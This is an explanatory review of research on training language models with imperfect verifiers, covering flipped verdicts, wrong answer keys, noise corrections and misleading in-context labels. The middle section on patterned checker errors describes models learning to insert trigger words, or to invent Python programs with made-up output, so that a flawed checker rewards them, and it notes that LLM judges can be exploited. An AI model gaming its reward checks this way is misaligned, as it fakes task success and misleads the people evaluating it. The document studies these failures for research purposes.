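The equation treats the mistakes as random. It also requires the model to answer correctly some of the time at the start. If it never does, p is 1, the factor (1 − p)² is zero, and training changes nothing. Even with a flawless verifier, the model improves about 127 times more slowly on a question it gets right 1% of the time than on one it gets right half the time.

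This problem is worse in practice because the equation describes the average over very many answers, while real groups are small. In a group of eight, a model with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of producing no right answer, in which case any answer that a faulty verifier accepts is wrong.

The basic equation also leaves out a common part of training. Many developers subtract a penalty, called the KL penalty, that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the starting model. When Rad and colleagues add this penalty, p no longer falls to zero but settles somewhere between zero and its starting value. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that with a fixed penalty and a positive J, a faulty verifier always leads to lower final accuracy than a flawless one. In their analysis, training settles where

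odds of a right answer = starting odds × e^(J/(βσ))

and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model starts at 30% accuracy and β is 2. Solving the formula gives a final accuracy of 54% with a flawless verifier, 41% with the verifier whose J is 0.5, and 36% with the one whose J is 0.25. If β is 0.1, all three end above 99%. Random mistakes therefore do cause a plateau when there is a penalty, but with a light one the loss may be too small to notice.

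### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests, which run a program and check its output, to determine whether each answer was correct, then reversed some of the results at random. Training lasted 1,410 steps, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 12.8%.

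| False positives | False negatives | J | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Accuracy rose, barely changed or collapsed, as the sign of J predicts. The collapse may be partly an artefact of the length limit. Answers that exceeded it automatically scored zero, which would have added false negatives if the failing model wrote longer answers.

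It is harder to tell whether the two models with a J of 0.3 were only learning more slowly or would have reached a lower final accuracy. Their accuracy was still rising when training stopped, which suggests slower learning. The equation also accounts for much of the gap between their gains and the gain with a flawless verifier. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is 52% of its flawless-verifier value for the verifier with only false negatives and 23% for the one with only false positives. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the gain with a flawless verifier. The match is worse when J is 0.7, where the equation gives 52% and the model achieved 73%. These estimates are rough, though, because they use a single average accuracy, while the equation applies to one question at a time.

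If the model with 70% false positives was learning at 23% of the normal speed, it would need more than 6,000 steps to catch up. Rad and colleagues stopped training long before that and take no position on where the curves would end, so the experiment doesn't rule out worse final performance.

The same calculation may explain why false positives did more harm at an equal J. A verifier that accepts very few answers has a small σ, and dividing by a small σ magnifies the scores of the answers it accepts. Rad and colleagues instead cite their late-stage formula, in which p shrinks in proportion to 1/t² when there are no false negatives and 1/t when there are some. But under that formula, false negatives do more harm in the long run, which is the opposite of what they observed.

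### Other experiments with flipped verdicts

Other teams' experiments disagree about how much random mistakes harm training. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen-2.5-7B still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0% on the standard MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9% for clean training. Both curves had flattened within 150 steps and there was no KL penalty, so the four-point gap looks more like slightly worse final performance than slower progress. Training failed when half the verdicts were reversed, which makes J 0.

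Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed some of the verifier's verdicts. Late in training, they measured the share of unit tests the model's programs passed on 90 other problems. The share was 89.0% when no verdicts were reversed. It stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of verdicts, was about two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%.

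The researchers are more cautious in the latest version of their paper than in its title. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 20% reversals runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they do not claim that 20% is safe in general. The effect of 40% reversals depended on the measure. The share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 0.814 to 0.756, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts was the same as for clean training. The model could still find the right programs but produced them less reliably.

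El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows final accuracy in per cent on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). A J of 0.7 means 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and a J of 0.3 means 30% and 40%.

| Model | Test | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
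|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

Llama-3.2-1B had the largest loss, falling to 35.0% accuracy with a 40% false positive rate and a 50% false negative rate. J was still positive, at 0.1, so the basic equation predicts slow progress towards full accuracy.

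### Mistakes shared by a whole group

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers reversed the verdicts. Lv and colleagues reversed them by question, so every answer to an affected question received the wrong verdict. They expected that reversing verdicts for individual answers instead would slow learning but have minimal effect on the final result.

Plesner and colleagues compared the two and found the opposite, that reversing the verdicts on single answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing single answers lowered it to 0.864. The best score of GLM4 9B, another open model, fell from 0.905 to 0.900 with whole groups reversed and to 0.866 with single answers reversed. The results for single answers come from only one or two runs per model, so the exact sizes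 of those drops are uncertain.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain this. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every score exactly. If this happens to 20% of groups, four groups push the model the right way for every one that pushes it back, and 60% of the normal push remains. In general, the share that remains is 1 minus twice the rate. (Clipping, a limit on the size of updates, makes this only approximate.)

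Reversing verdicts individually produces the same verdicts on average as reversing whole groups, but standardization distorts them. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right. Reversing all eight verdicts gives eight zeros, so every standardized score is zero and the group has no effect on training. Reversing one verdict gives that answer a score of −2.65 and the others +0.38, so training pushes the model away from a right answer. These pushes cancel over many groups, but they keep disturbing the model on questions it has already mastered.

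Plesner and colleagues also generated new random mistakes each time a question came up, so a group with reversed verdicts in one pass would probably have correct ones in the next. With a wrong answer key, the same mistake would recur in every pass.

### Differences between models

The only property of the model in the equation is its current accuracy, yet models with the same J fared very differently. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of verdicts were reversed. J was 0.4, so according to the equation the model should only have learned more slowly. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning, and note that it did poorly even with correct verdicts.

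When Plesner and colleagues trained the same Llama model on Python problems without any noise, its score peaked at 0.658 early in training and fell to 0.505 by the end. The wrong verdicts in the mathematics experiment may have brought on a decline that this model is prone to anyway, although the two teams used different tasks and training methods.

Qwen models may look robust to wrong rewards because they can improve with little information about which answers are correct. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, then fell as its answers grew too long to finish. The researchers concluded that the training mostly drew out reasoning skills the model already had.

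Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though J was 0. Researchers still dispute why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lv and colleagues' finding that a related Qwen model tolerated wrong verdicts on the same test is therefore weak evidence that other models would.

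A model's family doesn't determine how much randomly wrong rewards hurt it, either. El Mansouri and colleagues found that the largest Qwen model lost 27.4 points at a J of 0.3, while the larger Llama model lost almost nothing.

Wrong verdicts can also damage skills outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after it trained on faulty mathematics verdicts. Testing only mathematics would not have revealed this drop.

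### Budget, clipping and the penalty

El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, which can make slower learning look like worse final performance. They also used a KL penalty, which they prove lowers the best performance the model can reach. Their results don't show how much of each drop in performance came from the short training run and how much came from the penalty, and only the first part would disappear with more training.

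Their main runs also had no clipping. GRPO normally uses clipping to limit how far a single update can change an answer's probability, so that a few extreme scores don't change the model too much. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping makes almost no difference when updates are small, but it may matter more in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that when El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, accuracy with faulty verdicts rose by about six points. This did not close the gap, but some of the larger losses were probably due to an unusually fragile setup.

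### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows the verifier's error rates, the program can adjust the rewards so that they are correct on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted two such methods from research on wrong labels. The backward correction replaces each verdict with

corrected reward = (verdict − false positive rate) / J

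If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 for an accepted answer and −0.3/0.5 = −0.6 for a rejected one. A right answer then receives 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, the same as from a flawless verifier.

In standard GRPO, this has no effect at all. Suppose the verifier accepts four of eight answers. The uncorrected verdicts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the scores are +1 and −1. The corrected rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores are (1.4 − 0.4)/1 = +1 and (−0.6 − 0.4)/1 = −1. The same happens with any rescaling that multiplies the verdicts by a positive number a and adds a number b:

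[(a × verdict + b) − (a × mean + b)] / (a × standard deviation) = (verdict − mean) / standard deviation

Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by skipping the standardization and using the corrected numbers in the update in place of the standardized scores.

The backward correction can make training unstable because it divides by J. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, J is 0.1 and the corrected rewards are +6 and −4, so a few wrong verdicts can have a large effect. The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate. It gives accepted answers a weight equal to that rate and rejected answers a weight of that rate minus 1, so at 20% false negatives the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones, with 30% false positives, average 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5, which is −J. On average, training pushes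 in the same direction as with a flawless verifier, but J times as hard. Cai and colleagues found the forward correction more stable when mistakes were frequent.

To estimate the false negative rate during training, they have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose a checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the second model overturns 12 of 40 sampled rejections. That implies about 120 false negatives among 720 right answers, or 17%. The estimate depends on the second model's accuracy and assumes that all 600 accepted answers were right.

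In one test, the checker's false negatives depended on the answer's format, which violates the assumption that mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy still reached 31.2% with the forward correction, compared with 20.4% without it. With real verifiers, the gains over training on an ordinary rule-based checker were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so doesn't cancel the correction. Subtracting the group mean removes the added number, leaving the reward signal divided by J. When J is 0.5, the correction doubles the reward signal and halves the relative influence of the KL penalty. It doesn't make the verdicts more reliable, and the recovery was uneven. At a J of 0.3, Qwen3-4B rose from 24.9% to 31.6%, about a quarter of the way back to its clean score. At a J of 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B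 rose from 59.8% to 71.0%, above its clean score of 65.7%. The researchers suggest that the correction can act as regularization.

For standard GRPO, they divide the corrected rewards by an estimate of the standard deviation that a flawless verifier's rewards would have had. When they tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with two real reward models, which are networks trained to judge answers, accuracy rose by 2.7 points with one and 2.8 with the other. They also tested the correction with the ordinary standard deviation, which by their argument should have changed nothing. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. The researchers take the fall as evidence that the full correction is necessary. But if the version with the ordinary standard deviation is equivalent to no correction, the fall is more likely due to chance, and gains of less than three points are hard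 to distinguish from chance too.

Their largest gain with a real reward model was 6.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B trained with Dr. GRPO. That reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. To measure these rates, the researchers set aside a fifth of the training problems and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them. The measured rates may be inaccurate, because a reward model might catch these altered answers more or less often than it catches a language model's own mistakes.

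Both corrections assume that the mistakes are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the wrong labels followed the model's own errors, and the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

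## Language models trained on rewards that err in a pattern

If a checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word, a language model trained on its rewards can learn to write that word. The model can't exploit random mistakes in this way, because no feature of an answer makes them more likely. Egashira and colleagues studied patterned mistakes by building them into an otherwise perfect checker.

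### A checker with built-in mistakes

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a close variant of GRPO. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions and trained on the faulty checker's verdicts. After training, each model answered another 500 questions 16 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

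| Checker's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack the mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
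| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

False negatives with a pattern mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers with the formatting mark, the models stopped using it and then learned much as usual. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost all right answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than with a perfect checker. If a checker instead rejected every answer to one type of question, the model couldn't avoid the errors by changing how it answered, and it would learn nothing about that type.

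OLMo seems to have plateaued at 80.0% and 84.6% rather than just learned more slowly, but it might have caught up in a longer run. The training program lowered the learning rate over the run, which flattens the learning curve whether or not the model has finished learning.

False positives that followed a pattern did much more harm. By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. Training stalled because the four answers to a question all score zero when they receive the same verdict.

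When the trigger word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. When it was "python", they wrote something resembling a Python program and made up its output, since they couldn't run it. One such answer gave −33.054 for the sum above, which comes to 79.637.

The equation for random errors can't account for this collapse because it assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. The checker still accepted every right answer, so Youden's J could fall to zero but no lower, and at zero the equation predicts no tendency for accuracy to rise or fall. Here, an answer containing the trigger always earned 1, while a model that was right 20% of the time earned an average of only 0.2 by attempting the sum, so training favoured imaginary programs over arithmetic.

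The plateaus were less severe than they appear from the average scores, at least for Qwen. After training with the "Certainly" checker, Qwen found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% after clean training, so it could still solve nearly as many questions, but less reliably. After training with the "python" checker, the figure was only 4.0%.

### Which patterns cause a collapse

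To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues looked at two properties of a trigger. One is how often it appears in the model's answers before training. The other, which they call conditional advantage, describes whether answers with the trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest:

conditional advantage = average true score of the answers that contain the trigger

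An answer's true score is the score it would get in training with a perfect checker. Suppose two of four answers are right, so the true scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If it appears in both wrong answers and one right one, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

The researchers collected 10,240 answers from OLMo and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of these runs show the pattern:

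| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at first | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Use the phrase when adding, with correct working |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Use the phrase in otherwise normal working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeat the instructions without answering |
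| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Answer correctly without the phrase |

A common phrase that tends to appear in bad answers makes performance collapse, because training reinforces the bad habit along with the phrase. If such a phrase is rare, the model usually drops it before it spreads, since right answers earn rewards without it. A phrase that tends to appear in good answers spreads even if it is rare at first, and accuracy then plateaus because nearly every answer earns a reward.

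The four examples don't fit the simple rule Gupta and Joshi use to summarise this result, that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two properties. The phrase "reason step by" lowered accuracy far more than "to the result", although its product is smaller in absolute terms (−0.017 versus 0.033).

A designer could rarely calculate conditional advantage in advance, because doing so requires knowing both the trigger and the correct answers. Someone who knew the trigger would normally fix the checker instead.

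### Why the starting error rate predicts little

A checker that makes fewer mistakes at the start of training can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer and restricted it to one side. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest it pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

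A checker that ruins one model's training can also be harmless to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" checker made no mistakes on its answers and the model learned as if the checker were perfect. But this model did worse than the others with most of the checkers that accepted near misses. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to push it toward correct ones, and its accuracy declined.

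A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When the checker accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps, but it ended below the clean level. At 50%, both models learned almost normally, probably because a model that is right more than half the time earns more reward by trying to solve the problem than by using the trigger.

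Occasional correct verdicts also helped. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. The models usually kept writing the trigger, so the faulty checker accepted every answer and had no further effect. They learned arithmetic from the steps with correct verdicts. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect checker on every second step.

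The main results held across three seeds and two other training algorithms, except that under one algorithm a model on a plateau began to decline slightly after about 200 steps. OLMo3-32B showed the same pattern in a shorter run. All these experiments use sums and mistakes that the researchers chose, whereas a real checker may have several faults that interact. In one test that combined two faults, a checker that rejected English protected Qwen from the "Certainly" trigger because Qwen was answering in Chinese, but the same combination made OLMo collapse.

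### Large gains from wrong answer keys

A checker can follow its rules correctly and still give wrong verdicts if its answer key is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a key containing only answers they believed to be wrong. To build the key, they had the model answer each training question many times, took its most common answer, and kept only the questions where that answer didn't match the original key. During training, they rewarded the model for giving that same answer again.

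Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct answer keys. Rewarding any answer that appeared in the requested box, right or wrong, raised accuracy by 13.8 points. The random rewards mentioned in the previous section come from the same study.

Wrong answer keys also helped general-purpose Qwen models, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse. The 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, were written after Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data ended. On those questions, even that model gained little from faulty rewards, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

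Shao and colleagues traced part of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before this training, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training on faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model open with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same habit ruined accuracy in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, but it helped here because this model was good at predicting its code's output.

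Code was only part of the explanation. When the researchers rewarded only wrong answers that contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was just as large, though it shrank on harder tests. They guessed at two other reasons. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them also rewards mostly sound reasoning. The model also has to finish its answer in a readable form to match any answer key.

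Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi report that it found the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains and saw improvements outside the Qwen family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to leaked test problems, and found that only correct rewards produced stable gains when the problems were new to the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that faulty rewards make the model fall back on memorised answers, and traces the change to particular layers of the network.

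In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

### The same keys after cleaning

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers from Shao and colleagues' key and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the program that compared answers did not match two forms of the same number.

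To clean the full set, they used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to find supposedly wrong answers that matched a valid one. They checked the final procedure by hand on 100 examples and found no errors. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the examples and left 12,769 problems.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned wrong keys. On MATH-500, its final accuracy was 9.0 points lower than that of the model trained on correct keys. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, another American competition. The model also did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. In the original study, wrong keys had beaten that reward by about 10 points on MATH-500. The change fits the idea that hidden right answers caused part of the original gain, though the two teams used different training systems.

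More training didn't close the gap. With wrong keys, average accuracy peaked at about step 200 and then declined, while with correct keys it kept rising until about step 600. The researchers continued each run for only another 50 steps and saw no improvement, but slow learning doesn't easily explain the early peak.

The model earned about two and a half times as much reward on average with the wrong keys as with correct ones, because the wrong keys were its own most common mistakes. Training therefore strengthened those mistakes. The model also explored less. With one attempt per problem, it did slightly better overall than the untrained model, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Its answers on AIME averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct keys.

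The harm was smaller when fewer keys were wrong. The average loss across the tests was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Why a wrong key differs from a flipped verdict

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15. If the grading program has a 20% chance of reversing each verdict, 15 passes 80% of the time and any other answer passes 20% of the time, so training favours 15 over many attempts. If the answer key wrongly lists 12, 15 always fails and 12 always passes, so more attempts only strengthen the mistake.

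Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish incorrect answer keys by whether the model ever produces the answer they list. If a key wrongly lists 12 and the model never answers 12, all its answers are marked wrong and it learns nothing from the problem. If the model sometimes answers 12, training makes that answer more likely.

Wrong answer keys lowered a model's final scores even when its answers never matched them. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and replaced some keys with text the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 44.5% with 10% of the keys replaced and 36.1% with half of them replaced. It had scored 24.8% before training, so it still learned from the correct keys.

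Zhu and Kang got a much worse result when they gave every problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer key, so that a right answer almost never earned a reward. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though they stopped training after two passes through the data.

The way GRPO calculates scores may explain why the model got worse instead of just failing to learn. Zhu and Kang used groups of 16 answers. If one answer matches a random key by luck, it scores +3.87 and the other 15 score −0.26 each. Right answers are usually among those 15. Each lucky match therefore pushes the model strongly towards an arbitrary guess and away from any correct reasoning in the group.

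### Human errors in database queries

Wrong answer keys also occur without deliberate corruption. Zhu and Kang studied a task in which a model translates a question, such as how many customers placed an order in May, into a database query. The model earns a reward if its query returns the same result as one written by a person.

They took 600 random training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection of such questions. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, which revealed mistakes in 372 examples, or 62%. They then trained five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a set that other people had already corrected, since almost a third of the original test examples had needed changes.

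Every model did better with the corrected examples, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Rewards had stopped rising by the end of the ten training passes, so slower learning alone is unlikely to explain the gap. This is stronger evidence about real advisors than the experiments with invented keys, because the errors came from people and the models were much larger. However, it covers only one task and one sample of 600 examples.

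### Remedies that did not close the gap

Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms on mathematics problems where half the answer keys were wrong. One was the forward correction from the previous section. The others changed how training averages and scales its updates, how strictly it limits them, or which groups of answers it uses. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training with correct keys.

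The forward correction assumes that every right answer has the same chance of rejection, but when half the answer keys are wrong, right answers always pass on some problems and always fail on others. The correction used the average rejection rate of 50%, which is wrong for both kinds of problem. Two of the algorithms drop any group of answers that all receive the same verdict. This removes wrong keys that the model never matches but keeps those it sometimes matches, which do more harm.

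On the database task, Zhu and Kang tested only the forward correction. Models trained with it on the original examples still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected examples.

Yang and colleagues report more success with a method that changes the keys during training. They noticed that early in training, accuracy rises almost as fast on problems with wrong keys as on problems with correct keys, because skills learned on one problem help with others. Their program therefore tracks the model's most common answer to each problem. If that answer has stayed the same over several passes and is becoming more common, it becomes the new key.

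This raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9% when half the answer keys had been replaced with text the model never wrote. Averaged across different shares of wrong keys, the gain was 3.6 points when the wrong keys were text of this kind and 3.9 points when they were wrong answers the model had produced.

These results are compatible with Zhu and Kang's, because their method depends on the right answer becoming the most common one. Its proof assumes that the model gives the right answer more often than the wrong key from the start. In Shao and colleagues' data, the wrong key is by design the model's most common answer, so the method would tend to confirm the mistake.

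### How far the findings agree

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent contradictions in this research disappear when one compares studies of the same kind of error. Studies that found training robust mostly reversed verdicts at random, while Zhu and Kang used answer keys that repeated the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, the kind of error determines whether training slows, plateaus or collapses, and the error rate affects the size of the loss.

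The review's evidence from real checkers mostly supports this. Rule-based checkers mostly make the milder mistake of rejecting right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. But fixing these wrong rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% in one experiment, so they may cause a small lasting loss as well as a delay. In another experiment, incomplete tests for programs, which accept some wrong code, inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on true accuracy. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps, which suggests the model never learned to exploit the gaps.

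Language models that act as judges are more vulnerable, because a model in training can learn to produce wrong outputs that the judge accepts. Training collapsed for this reason in several of the studies in the review. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is only a rough guide to this risk. Accuracy can also overstate the benefit of a better checker. One checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based program but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

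The review's categories don't fit every case. Gupta and Joshi class wrong answer keys that follow the model's own errors as mistakes a model cannot exploit, but Zhu and Kang's model earned far more reward from those keys than from correct ones. Unlike a trigger word, each wrong key applies to only one problem, so the model can't learn one trick that works everywhere. That may be why performance plateaued rather than collapsing to near zero.

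The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models could still learn mathematics and science from noisy rewards. Llama models on mathematics, and Qwen models on puzzles about graphs, did worse once half or more of the answer keys were wrong. The Llama models earned nearly the same training reward however many keys were wrong, which suggests that they were memorising the keys. Training a Llama model first on extra mathematical text and worked reasoning let it learn in settings where it had failed.

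The review covers 58 studies, but their evidence is narrow. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even with random rewards. Most tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single random seed. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of the checkers used for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, although audits have already found exploitable faults in those checkers.

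## Misleading examples and advice given in the prompt

The wrong rewards in the last two sections changed a model's weights, but wrong text in a prompt does not. A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but it loses what it learned once the examples are no longer in its context. Misleading advice in a prompt can therefore do lasting harm only if a program saves it and adds it to later prompts, as many agents now do with notes on their past attempts.

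Speed and final performance therefore need new definitions. For examples in a prompt, the learning curve plots accuracy against the number of examples, and final performance is the accuracy reached once more examples stop helping. For an agent with a memory, the curve plots success against the number of tasks it has worked through. A test that gives a model one wrong hint and records one answer produces no curve, so it shows how easily a hint misleads the model but not whether the model would recover.

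### Random labels and flipped labels

Early experiments suggested that wrong labels in a prompt's examples hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 labelled examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, then replaced every label with a random one. Across six models, the largest being GPT-3, and two ways of reading out an answer, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. The loss stayed small however many examples they used, and accuracy barely rose beyond eight examples, whether the labels were right or random.

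Other changes to the examples did more harm. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when answers were read out in the ordinary way. The examples had mainly shown the models what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible, and the models had already learned the rule that connects the two.

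A year later, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, seemed to find the opposite. They flipped the labels, so that positive reviews became "negative" and negative ones "positive". Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. Guessing would have scored 50%.

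The two results are compatible. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so random labels contain no rule that could conflict with the model's own. Flipped labels contain a consistent rule, and a model that learns better from examples also learns a false rule better. The models differed too. GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, never fell clearly below guessing in the later experiment, even with every label flipped. Training a model to follow instructions also made it less likely to adopt the flipped rule.

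When the examples in a prompt have flipped labels, some small models stop following the true rule without learning the false one. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), such models gave the flipped label for 51.6% of film reviews in one collection and 52.6% in another, which is close to guessing.

Giving the model more examples doesn't eliminate the harm from wrong labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared correct and flipped labels using as many examples as each model could take. Flipped labels usually still lowered accuracy significantly on tasks the model could otherwise do, so the harm was not just slower learning.

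Examples with flipped labels can also be worse than no examples. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) found this in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task. Min and colleagues had found that models did better with entirely wrong labels than with none, but the models largely knew those tasks already.

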